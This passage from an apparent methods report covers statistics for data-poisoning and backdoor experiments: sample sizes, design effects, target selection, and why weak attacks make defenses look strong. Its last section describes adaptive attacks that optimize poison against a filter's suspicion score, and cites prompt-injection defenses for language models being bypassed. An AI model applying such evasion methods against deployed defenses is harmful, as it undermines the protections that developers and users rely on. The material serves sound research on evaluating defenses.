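Fisher's exact test suits independent runs. Suppose an attack succeeds in nine of ten runs without a defense and in five of ten with it. If the defense had no effect, the 14 successes would be equally likely to fall on any 14 of the 20 runs, which allows 38,760 arrangements. In 2,730 of these, or 7.0%, at least nine successes fall in the undefended group. Doubling this to include equally large differences in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

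Chance alone would produce a drop at least as large as the one from 90% to 50% in about one experiment in seven. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Newcombe's method, which Gyevnár and colleagues use for their comparisons, combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates and gives an interval of about 0 to 68 percentage points for the difference.

Three runs per condition cannot give a significant result with Fisher's test. Even three successes against none has a p-value of 0.10, because this split and its mirror image make up 2 of the 20 possible arrangements. With five runs per condition, five successes against one is barely significant, with a p-value of 0.048.

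To plan a comparison, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference worth finding and the power, which is the probability of detecting it. For a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

$$
n\approx\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets how large an observed difference must be to count as significant, and the 0.84 adds enough runs for a real difference to pass that mark four times in five.

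Distinguishing 50% from 30% takes 93 runs per condition, and distinguishing 90% from 80% takes 199. Fisher's test is conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues note, so an experimenter who uses it needs about 103 and 219. Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. Seven runs per condition give 84% power to distinguish 90% from 10%, by an exact calculation made for this report. But with ten runs per condition, an experiment on a defense that cuts the success rate from 90% to 50% gives a significant result only 30% of the time. A reader could easily mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence that the defense doesn't work.

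### Runs matched by seed

An experimenter can also train both conditions on the same seeds and compare the results seed by seed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this for two kinds of game-playing agent, using 30 seeds that each fix the starting weights, the order of the training maps and the random choice of actions.

McNemar's test compares paired runs with yes-or-no outcomes. Pairs in which both runs succeed or both fail don't help determine which condition is better, so the test uses only the pairs that differ. Let $b$ be the number of seeds on which the attack succeeds only without the defense, and $c$ the number on which it succeeds only with the defense. If the defense has no effect, each differing pair is equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$.

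Suppose the nine and five successes from the earlier example came from ten shared seeds, and the attack never succeeded with the defense on a seed where it had failed without it. Then $b=4$ and $c=0$. The p-value depends on the version of the test:

- The exact version doubles the probability of four heads in four tosses: 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125.
- The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed result from that: 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625.
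- The large-sample version uses $z=(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}=2$, which gives 0.046.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version was so conservative that they advise against it. The large-sample version's error rate exceeded the intended 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p version's error rate never exceeded 5%, and it had nearly as much power as the large-sample version, so it suits a small poisoning experiment. The experimenter should choose it before seeing the results, because in this example the choice of version determines whether the defense appears to work.

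Matching runs by seed saves runs only if runs with the same seed tend to have the same outcome. By this report's calculation, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 30% one takes about 37 pairs if the defense turns some successes into failures and changes no other outcomes. It takes about 96 pairs if the two runs in each pair are unrelated, in which case matching saves no runs.

Matched victims trained from scratch may well be nearly unrelated, because training amplifies even tiny differences. A filter that removes a few training examples introduces a fairly large difference, so a shared seed probably won't keep two victims similar. Matching is more promising when the defense repairs a finished model, since both conditions can start from the same victim run. It may also help when the seed decides which examples the attacker poisons, as it does in Lelle's experiments.

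### Trigger rates

The usual interval for an average trigger rate over $n$ victim runs, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, is the t-interval:

$$
\bar r\pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2
$$

The multiplier $t$ replaces 1.96 because the experimenter estimates the standard deviation from the same few runs. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses this interval for attack success rates measured with three or four training seeds.

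With 22 poisoned examples, Lelle's three seeds had a mean trigger rate of 0.689 and a standard deviation of 0.217. The 95% confidence interval for the mean has a half-width of 4.30 × 0.217 / √3 = 0.54, so it extends from 0.15 to above 1 and rules out only mean trigger rates below 0.15.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula divides by $n-1$, while Lelle's standard deviations appear to come from dividing by $n$. At 23 poisoned examples, no three rates measured on 60 prompts can produce the published mean and standard deviation unless the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by $n$. Correcting for this raises the half-width at 22 examples to 0.66.

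The first few additional seeds narrow the interval the most, because they shrink both the multiplier and the standard error. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.217, five runs would give ±27 points, ten would give ±16, and 21 would give ±10.

The t-interval also assumes that the rates roughly follow a bell curve. That assumption failed badly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, where Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic with random rewards. Over 16 runs, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points, but the best run reached 80% and accounted for about 66 of the 72 points that all 16 gained together. Someone who picked three of these runs at random would have missed the best one 81% of the time and seen almost no effect. When backdoors either take hold or don't, as in *SilentCall*, it's better to classify each run as a success or failure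 and use a Wilson interval.

For comparing average trigger rates, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds. The experimenter trains both conditions on each seed, calculates the standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences, and chooses the smallest difference $\Delta$ that would matter. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, had earlier explained how to choose the number of seeds for comparisons in reinforcement learning. For 80% power, the standard approximation is

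$$
n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s_d^2}{\Delta^2}
$$

If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of 10 points matters, this gives 32 seeds, or 64 trainings. That number is uncertain because the standard deviation is estimated from the pilot. With ten pilot seeds, the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. The number of seeds needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from 15 to 105.

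### Counting inputs as runs

Lelle's three adapters each classified 60 triggered prompts, for 180 answers in total. Incorrectly treating these as 180 independent trials gives a standard error of √(0.689 × 0.311 / 180), or 3.5 points, and an interval from 62% to 76%. This interval is one-eighth as wide as the t-interval from the same data.

Triggered prompts tend to succeed or fail together on the same adapter, so the 180 answers aren't independent. Testing 6,000 prompts would shrink the false interval to about ±1 point, but there would still be only three victim runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) correctly treats a training run from one seed as the unit of replication, and counts saved versions of the model from the same run as repeated measurements of that run.

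*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of a similar mistake in tests of language models. Each test had 100 mathematics problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual interval, which treats the problems as independent, was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its width did not reveal the larger variation. It contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with ten.

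A narrow interval around a trigger rate is still correct if the claim is about one trained model, such as one a company is about to release. For a claim about the attack, $n$ is the number of victim runs.

### Lookup table

The table assumes one fixed poisoned dataset, independent runs, 95% confidence and, for comparisons, 80% power. When a comparison has a range, the lower number comes from the approximation above and the higher number is for Fisher's test.

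| Aim | Victim runs |
|---|---|
| Show a success rate below 50%, if no run succeeds | 5 |
| Show a success rate below 20%, if no run succeeds | 14 |
| Show a success rate below 10%, if no run succeeds | 29 |
| Show a success rate below 5%, if no run succeeds | 59 |
| Show a success rate below 1%, if no run succeeds | 299 |
| Estimate a success rate near 50% to ±20 points | 24 |
| Estimate a success rate near 50% to ±10 points | 96 |
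| Estimate a success rate near 50% to ±5 points | 385 |
| Estimate a success rate near 90% to ±5 points | 139 |
| Distinguish 90% from 10% | 7 per condition |
| Distinguish 90% from 50% | 20 to 25 per condition |
| Distinguish 50% from 30% | 93 to 103 per condition |
| Distinguish 90% from 80% | 199 to 219 per condition |
| Estimate a mean trigger rate to ±10 points, if runs have a standard deviation of 10 points | 7 |
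| Estimate a mean trigger rate to ±10 points, if runs have a standard deviation of 20 points | 18 |

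## Dividing the runs between targets and repeated trainings

The lookup table above assumes a single poisoned dataset. Most poisoning papers are meant to measure how often an attack works on targets in general, and every new target needs its own poisoned dataset. An experimenter who has enough compute for 80 victim runs could train one victim for each of 80 targets, eight for each of ten, or all 80 for a single target. The precision of the resulting estimate depends heavily on which split they choose.

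### The variance of a two-level design

Suppose an experimenter draws $n$ targets at random, crafts one poisoned dataset for each, and trains $m$ victims on each dataset. Target $i$ has a true success rate $p_i$, and the experimenter measures a rate $\hat p_i$. The measured rate can miss the attack's overall rate $p$ for two reasons: the target may be easier or harder than average, and its $m$ runs may be lucky or unlucky. The first source has variance $B=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, the between-target variance. The second has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/m$, which averages $W/m$ over the targets, where $W=\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ is the average within-target variance. The two add up, and averaging over $n$ independent targets divides the sum by $n$:

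$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}
$$

Extra runs per target shrink only the second term. If the ten targets in a study happen to be easy to attack, a thousand runs on each will give a precise success rate for those ten, but that rate will still be too high for targets in general.

The two variances always add up to the variance of a single run, because

$$
B+W=\big(\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]-p^2\big)+\big(p-\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]\big)=p(1-p)
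$$

With one run per target, the formula therefore reduces to the ordinary $p(1-p)/n$, and the intervals for independent runs apply. With more runs per target, the variance is larger than it would be for $nm$ independent runs. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

$$
\frac{B/n+W/(nm)}{(B+W)/(nm)}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{B}{B+W}
$$

If half of the variance is between targets ($\rho=0.5$), eight runs per target give a design effect of 4.5, so 80 runs estimate the success rate about as precisely as 18 independent ones.

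Medical statisticians know this formula from trials that assign whole groups of patients, such as everyone at one clinic, to the same treatment. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes the simplest analysis of such a trial, which reduces each group to its average and treats the averages as independent observations. In a poisoning experiment, the experimenter calculates the success rate for each of the $n$ targets and divides the standard deviation of these rates by $\sqrt n$. This gives a correct standard error for any $m$ and doesn't require knowing $B$ or $W$.

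Planning the next experiment does require separate estimates, and for those the experimenter needs at least two runs per target. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the following estimators, where $s^2$ is the variance of the measured rates:

$$
\hat W=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i),\qquad \hat B=s^2-\frac{\hat W}{m}
$$

Their own experiments tested language models that write programs, using programming problems in place of targets and five answers to each problem in place of victim runs.

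### Ten targets with eight victims each

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced gradient matching in *Witches' Brew*. This attack alters the poisoned images until the weight updates they cause point in the same direction as the updates that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. For each experiment on CIFAR-10, they drew ten random cases, each with its own target, wrong label and images to poison. They crafted one poisoned dataset per case and trained eight new victim networks on each dataset.

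The attack succeeded in 69 of 80 runs (86.25%) on a small convolutional network. Geiping and colleagues reported a standard error of 9.43 percentage points, which they correctly calculated from the ten per-target averages. If all 80 runs had been independent, the standard error would have been √(0.8625 × 0.1375 / 80), or 3.85 points. The square of the ratio between these two errors, called the design effect, is 6.0, so the 80 runs gave about as precise an estimate as 13 independent runs would have.

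By this report's calculation, only one set of ten results fits both published figures: seven targets with eight successes in eight runs, one with seven, one with six, and one with none. The match also requires dividing by ten in the variance. Dividing by nine, as is usual for a sample, raises the standard error to 9.9 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the one target on which the attack failed every time. The other nine would have given a success rate of 96% with a standard error of 3 points. If one target in ten resists an attack, a random draw of ten will miss all such targets 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the experimenter will then report a rate that is too high but looks precise.

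These ten results give $\hat W=0.034$ and $\hat B=0.095$. Even unlimited further runs on the same ten targets would reduce the standard error only from 9.9 to 9.7 points.

The design effect varied by attack and network. The table compares the standard errors in *Witches' Brew* with those that 80 independent runs would give.

| Attack and victim | Success rate | Reported standard error | If runs were independent | Design effect |
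|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, small network | 86.25% | 9.43 points | 3.85 points | 6.0 |
| Gradient matching, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 3.87 points | 3.35 points | 1.3 |
| MetaPoison, small network | 35.00% | 11.01 points | 5.33 points | 4.3 |
| MetaPoison, ResNet-18 | 42.50% | 8.33 points | 5.53 points | 2.3 |

With only ten targets, one unusual image can change a design effect a lot, so the table is weak evidence that targets differ less on ResNet-18. But it does show that an experimenter can't assume a design effect near 1.

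On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images, Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim model per case. The attack worked 80% of the time at one of the smaller amounts of poison, presumably in eight of ten cases. With one run per case, the results aren't clustered, so the ordinary Wilson interval of 49% to 94% applies. But without repeated runs, there is no way to tell whether the two failures came from hard targets or unlucky seeds.

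They also tested a commercial service, Google's Cloud AutoML, which hides its training method from customers. They uploaded one poisoned dataset, meant to make the model label an otter as a Labrador retriever, and had the service train on it five times. The wrong label was among the model's five most likely answers every time, but it came first only once. One success in five gives a Wilson interval of 4% to 62% for that dataset, and the experiment doesn't show how the attack would do on other targets. Huang and colleagues attacked the same service using ten target birds with two runs each, which is a much better basis for a general claim.

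### How much targets differ

Huang and colleagues compared targets directly by attacking 20 airplane images with poisoned frogs. Success varied strongly from one airplane to the next. The text of their paper gives 20 victim runs per target, while the chart's caption gives 12. If the attack had a 50% chance of success on every airplane, the measured rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for 20 runs per target or 14 for 12. Only variation clearly larger than that is evidence of real differences between the images.

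They also compared all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. To limit the computation, they trained on a tenth of the dataset and used five targets with two runs each for every pair. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a measured rate of 70% for one pair has a standard error of about 18 points, which is too large for most comparisons between single pairs to be reliable. Averaging over pairs gives limited help because pairs with the same target class can share targets. Trucks came out as the hardest target class, but that finding is based on only five truck images, which were the targets for every poison class.

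Xu and colleagues used many more targets in their September 2026 study. Their airplane experiment, described earlier, used gradient matching on 900 cases (100 images with nine wrong labels each). The attack succeeded in all eight runs in 528 cases, in at most three runs in 157, and in four to seven runs in the other 215. Together with the average success rate of 78.94%, these counts allow a rough estimate of $B$ and $W$, made here in four steps:

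1. Assume that the 215 middle cases are spread evenly over four, five, six and seven successes. Their average is then 68.75%.
2. For the overall average to be 78.94%, the 157 hard cases must average about 22%.
3. Assume that the hard cases vary about as much as an even spread over zero to three successes would. The 900 measured rates then have a variance of about 0.093, and $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ averages 0.073.
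4. The estimators above give $W$ = 8/7 × 0.073 = 0.084 and $B$ = 0.093 − 0.084/8 = 0.083.

Between-target and within-target variance are therefore about equal, with $\rho$ near 0.5. Filling in the missing counts differently can give values of $W$ from 0.03 to 0.11 and of $\rho$ from 0.32 to 0.80. A second set of results supports the estimate of $W$. Xu and colleagues report a mean success rate of 57%, with a spread of 42 points, for the wrong label that worked worst on a different selection of airplanes. If that spread is a standard deviation over images, $W$ is again about 0.08. $B$ is twice as large there, as expected, because they picked the images from the two extremes of difficulty.

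A case in this calculation is one image with one wrong label, and nine cases share each image. The standard error of the overall average is somewhere between 1.0 point, which assumes the cases are independent, and 3.0 points, which assumes all nine cases for an image always have the same success rate. The average applies only to airplanes. Cats and dogs were easier targets, and even the least successful wrong label worked more than 90% of the time on them.

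### The cheapest number of runs per target

With $B=0.083$ and $W=0.084$, an experimenter could divide 80 victim runs in these ways:

| Targets | Runs per target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 8 | 9.7 points |
| 20 | 4 | 7.2 points |
| 40 | 2 | 5.6 points |
| 80 | 1 | 4.6 points |

If adding a target took no resources beyond its training run, one run per target would always be best. The same logic applies to tests of language models. In an experiment on a large set of multiple-choice questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the budget for more questions first.

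But each new target also requires crafting, which can cost more than training. Let $c$ be the cost of crafting one poisoned dataset and $v$ the cost of one victim run. A budget $K$ pays for $n=K/(c+mv)$ targets. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{K}\Big(B+\frac Wm\Big)(c+mv)=\frac1K\Big(Bc+Wv+mBv+\frac{Wc}{m}\Big)
$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with $m$ and the other shrinks, and setting the derivative $Bv-Wc/m^2$ to zero gives the cheapest number of runs per target:

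$$
m^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{c}{v}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}
$$

Geiping and colleagues estimate that crafting one poisoned dataset with MetaPoison takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Huang and colleagues trained their victim models for 200 passes, so crafting takes about 44 times as much computation as one training run. If $W/B$ is about 1 for this attack too, the design that needs the least computation has √44, or about seven, runs per target. Huang and colleagues used six in their main test.

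Ten targets with seven runs each would then take about 103,000 passes and give a standard error of 9.7 points. With about the same number of passes, 11 targets with one run each would give 12.3 points, and eight targets with 20 runs each would give 10.4. A moderate mistake in $m$ therefore raises the standard error only slightly. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* reports a similar pattern for medical measurements. When recruiting a patient cost six times as much as taking a sample, four samples per patient was the cheapest design, three cost only 3% more, and one cost 45% more.

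Crafting poisons with gradient matching takes much less computation. Geiping and colleagues altered the images in 250 steps from each of eight starting points. With 500 poisoned images, that is a million image passes, or 20 passes through CIFAR-10. Each step takes more computation than an ordinary training step, so crafting a dataset takes roughly as much as training one victim for 40 passes. This excludes the clean network used for crafting, which all targets can share. When crafting and training a victim take about the same computation, the most efficient design has one run per target. The computation needed for ten targets with eight runs each would instead cover 45 targets with one run each, lowering the standard error from 9.7 to 6.1 points.

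Two runs per target is a good compromise in such a case. With the same total number of runs, the experimenter could use 30 targets and estimate both $B$ and $W$, and the standard error would be only slightly worse, at 6.5 points. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for programming tests. On about 80% of the problems, their models either succeeded on all five attempts or failed on all five, so for the median model unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14%. They recommend two or three runs per problem, mainly to learn how the variance divides.

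An experimenter who doesn't know $\rho$ can plan for the worst plausible value, as *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) does for therapy groups. That is the largest value, because repeated runs then add the least information. For MetaPoison's ratio of per-target to per-run compute, the most efficient $m$ falls from about ten to about three as $\rho$ rises across the estimated range of 0.32 to 0.80, so the cautious choice is three runs per target on more targets.

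In a small experiment, giving every target the same number of runs is safer than giving extra runs to the targets whose outcomes seem to vary most. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI systems, proposes the unequal division for repeated test questions. It runs a small pilot on every question, then distributes the remaining runs in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. With yes-or-no outcomes, estimates from a small pilot can be badly wrong. If a target has a true success rate of 50%, there is a 50% chance that two pilot runs will have the same outcome. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, and it gets no more runs, although it needs them most. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that noise from a small pilot can make such a plan less efficient than an equal division.

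### Predicting which targets are hard

Another way to reduce the error is to choose a sample with the right mix of easy and hard targets. Xu and colleagues propose four ways to measure a target's difficulty using only clean models, without running an attack.

Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. The experimenter trains $M$ clean networks for $N$ passes each, checks after every pass whether the network classifies the target correctly, and takes the share of correct answers:

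$$
\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f_{j,k}(x_t)=y_t\}
$$

Here $y_t$ is the target's true label and $f_{j,k}$ is network $j$ after pass $k$. A high EPA means that clean networks classify the image correctly from early in training and rarely change that prediction, which should make the image hard to poison. The attacker got the intended misclassification in 22% of runs for a car with an EPA of 0.999, and in 99% of runs for a car with an EPA of 0.03. The dominant prediction score replaces the true label with the label the networks predict most often, so it also works on unlabeled images.

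Neither measure depends on the label the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues define the poisoning distance, which is the smallest single step that makes a clean model with weights $\theta_c$ give the attacker's label:

$$
\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,\theta_c-\eta g)=y_{\text{adv}}\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta L(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta_c)
$$

The fourth measure is a minimum share of poisoned data, calculated from the weights at the end of that step using an earlier theorem. With less poison than this, training can't settle at those weights.

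To use EPA for stratified sampling, an experimenter would rank the possible targets by EPA, divide them into groups of equal size, and draw the same number from each. This prevents the sample from consisting mostly of easy targets by accident, and the differences between groups no longer contribute to $B$. If EPA and attack success are related roughly linearly, stratifying removes a share of the between-target variance equal to their squared correlation. On 200 randomly chosen airplanes, EPA's correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so stratifying would remove about 2%. For another attack, Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, and stratifying would remove about 26%.

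The weak correlation is compatible with the large gap between 47.28% and 93.83% reported earlier, because those averages came from the 50 airplanes with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. Most images lie between these extremes, where EPA is a poor predictor of gradient matching's success. On TinyImageNet, EPA failed to predict which images were hard to attack. With one choice of wrong label, gradient matching succeeded 66% of the time on the images EPA ranked hardest and 25% on those it ranked easiest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few images per class to learn the classes well.

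EPA also takes a lot of computation. Calculating it for CIFAR-10 involved training 100 clean networks, more than the 80 victim runs in a typical experiment, although one set of clean networks can be reused for many attacks. A network's confidence at the end of training would take much less computation, but it didn't predict success. The poisoning distance needs only a trained model and takes about a second per image for all nine wrong labels, so it is more practical for a small study.

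Before drawing the targets, an experimenter should also use clean models to exclude pairs of image and wrong label that would count as successes without any poison. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs because the clean model already gave the image the attacker's label. Such pairs are most likely among images with a low EPA.

### Hardest targets or the average

Xu and colleagues argue that papers should report success on the hardest targets instead of an average over random ones, because security guarantees concern the worst case and an average can hide that an attack works only on easy images. Adding more poison doesn't necessarily make hard targets easy to attack. On the ten CIFAR-10 images with the highest EPA, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success only from 64% to 73%.

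Their proposal makes sense for someone who claims that an attack is powerful, but a defender's worst case is the easiest target. An attacker who will accept any of a thousand images as the target can choose a vulnerable one, so the success rate on the hardest images would greatly understate the threat. Xu and colleagues recognize this when they advise defenders to protect the images with the lowest EPA first.

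The average is also useful because it estimates the chance of success against a target that the attacker didn't choose for its weakness, allows comparison with older results, and doesn't rely on a difficulty measure that may fail on a new dataset. A sensible report would give the average over random targets with its standard error, along with the per-target rates so that readers could see both ends of the range.

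Estimating the success rate for each target takes more runs than estimating the average across targets. An attack with a true success rate of 90% on some target will succeed in all of eight runs 43% of the time, so some of the 528 perfect scores in the airplane experiment probably belong to targets on which the attack sometimes fails. If an experimenter selects the hardest targets by their failures in the same runs used to measure success, chance will make those targets look harder than they are. Selecting them with a measure from clean models, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids this error.

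### When to use many runs on few targets

Sometimes the question is about one particular poisoned dataset, as when a company finds poisoned images in its own training data and wants to know how likely they are to work. The between-target variance is then irrelevant, so every run should use that dataset, and the single-dataset intervals from the previous section apply.

The same applies to a fixed list of targets if nobody intends to generalize beyond it. The variance of the average is then only $W/(nm)$. For the ten datasets behind the 86.25% in *Witches' Brew*, the standard error is √(0.034/80), or 2.1 points, compared with 9.9 points for new targets. Treating all 80 runs as independent gives 3.85 points, which is too large for these ten datasets and too small for new targets. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval in their programming tests was likewise about half as wide as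 it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the problems tested.

Comparing two attacks on the same targets also removes part of the between-target variance, since an image that is hard for one attack tends to be hard for the other. For this reason, Geiping and colleagues used the same ten cases for every method. They had tuned their attack on different cases, and they encouraged later researchers to draw new and larger samples so that attacks wouldn't become fitted to those ten.

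Questions about the crafting procedure may also call for many runs on one target. To test whether crafting gives equally strong poison every time, Huang and colleagues crafted six sets of poisoned dog images for one target bird, changing only the random seed, and trained 300 victims on each set. About half of the victims misclassified the bird, and the distributions of the adversarial loss were almost identical across the six sets. At a success rate of 50%, 300 runs give a standard error of 2.9 points, so a large difference between the sets would have been visible. The result suggests that luck in crafting adds little to $B$ for this attack, though the test covered only one bird. Spreading the 1,800 runs over hundreds of birds would have given a far better estimate of the average success rate, but it would have mixed the effect of crafting with the differences between the birds.

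## Testing a defense without mistaking a weak attack for a strong one

Suppose a researcher trains five victim models on poisoned data with a new defense in place, and all five classify the target correctly. The defense may have stopped the attack, or the attack may still work fairly often and have failed all five times by chance. The researcher may also have crafted weak poison, and a more careful attacker would have succeeded.

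Let $p^*$ be the success rate of the best attack that an informed attacker could mount against the defense, $p_a$ the true success rate of the attack that the researcher tested, and $\hat p$ the share of victim runs in which it succeeded. The gap between the rate that matters and the measured one is

$$
p^*-\hat p=\underbrace{(p^*-p_a)}_{\text{attack weakness}}+\underbrace{(p_a-\hat p)}_{\text{sampling error}}
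$$

More training runs reduce sampling error, but they don't correct for a weak attack. Suppose the best attack would succeed 60% of the time against a defense, and the researcher tests one that succeeds 10% of the time. A thousand victim runs will give a rate of about 10%, accurate to within two points, but taking that as the defense's failure rate would understate it by about 50 points. Sampling error averages zero, whereas a weak attack always makes the defense look better than it is. Confidence intervals and upper bounds don't account for this, because they describe only $p_a$, the success rate of the attack that was tested.

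### Failures by chance

An attack with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing in all five of five independent runs, and an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing in all ten of ten. The table, calculated for this report, gives the chance of seeing no successes.

| True success rate | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
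| 40% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

A defense that lets this attack through one time in five, on average, will still block it in all five runs of a five-run test about a third of the time.

Repeating runs on the same targets, instead of testing new ones, makes false reassurance more likely. Suppose the attack has a 20% success rate because it always works on one target in five and never on the others. If it is run twice on each of five random targets, all ten runs fail 33% of the time. Five runs, one per target, would all fail just as often, because the second run on each target only repeats the first result.

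### Why the attack has to fit the defense

The best evidence on weak attacks comes from research on evasion attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* how they broke the 13 defenses mentioned earlier. They needed only well-known techniques, even though nearly all of the papers proposing those defenses had already included an adaptive attack.

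The original attacks were often weak for simple reasons. One defense ran two checks on each input, and its designers attacked it with a loss function that added up four separate goals. Their code also left out a standard step of the attack algorithm. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that two loss functions that normally perform alike gave success rates of 8.5% and 32%. They looked for the cause and found the missing step. They then built a simpler attack that cut the defended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

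In another case they at first overlooked a mistake in the designers' attack. The defense used a separate detector for each class, and the attack tried to fool all of them at once, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Correcting the attack reduced the model's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

Tramèr and colleagues also state an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is not robust. Passing tests against older attacks, including adaptive attacks on older defenses, is therefore only a sanity check. They argue that a person has to design the attack for each defense, and that no automatic tool can replace this work.

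Five years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defenses for language models. They got past 12 recent defenses against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They list poisoning and backdoor defenses among the areas with a similar history.

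In poisoning, an adaptive attacker can often turn the defender's own measurement into a goal. If a filter removes examples with a high suspicion score $R$, the attacker can search for poison that keeps both the adversarial loss and the score low:

$$
\min_{D_p}\; L_{\text{adv}}(D_p)+\lambda R(D_p)
$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much attack strength the attacker will give up for stealth. Li and colleagues cite several attacks that weakened the signals that filters rely on without losing success. This doesn't always work. In their own tests of BadCLIP++, described earlier, the changes that hid the poison also made it ineffective. Nobody can tell in advance which will happen with a new defense, so the researcher has to run the attack.

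Some papers offer an argument instead of a test. Han and colleagues propose a filter that compares each training example with a small set that a person has already checked. They describe two ways to evade the filter, making new poison look less like the known poison or more like the known clean data, and leave testing them to future work.

The defense in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) would fail if an attacker could make effective poisons that form clusters with similar gradients. The paper argues that this would make optimizing the poison "prohibitive" and might weaken the attack. That may be true, but an attacker may be able to run a computation that is too long for a research project. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense offers no real security if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it.

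### How the cost of training joins the two errors

Researchers who attack a trained model can check with little compute whether running the attack longer would make it stronger. For one defense, Tramèr and colleagues raised the number of attack steps to 200 and the number of random restarts to ten. Accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, which suggested that further steps or restarts would add little.

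A poisoning researcher can also double the number of crafting steps, but has to train victim models to find out whether that helped. By this report's calculation, detecting a rise in the success rate from 11% to 12% would take about 16,000 training runs per condition. A realistic check of ten or twenty runs can detect only large improvements.

An attacker doesn't need all these runs. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) presents an attack that changes only the labels of training examples. Mounting the attack once takes just under one hour on a graphics processor, but evaluating it took about 2,595 hours, because the results are averages over ten victims and required about 3,490 victim models in total. Those victim runs account for about 90% of the computing time.

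A researcher with a limited budget is likely to tune the attack too little and then measure it with too few runs. Suppose ten variants of an adaptive attack seem plausible. Against the defense, nine succeed 20% of the time and one succeeds 60%. The researcher trains a few victims on each variant and keeps the variant with the most successes, breaking ties at random. The chances of keeping the strong variant, calculated for this report, are as follows.

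| Victim runs per variant | Total runs for tuning | Chance of choosing the strong variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 27% |
| 2 | 20 | 40% |
| 5 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 100 | 85% |

A researcher who has enough compute for 20 runs might use ten for tuning and ten for the final measurement. In 73% of such experiments, the final ten runs would measure an attack that succeeds 20% of the time, even though one of the candidates succeeds 60% of the time. The published confidence interval wouldn't account for the chance that tuning picked a weaker attack.

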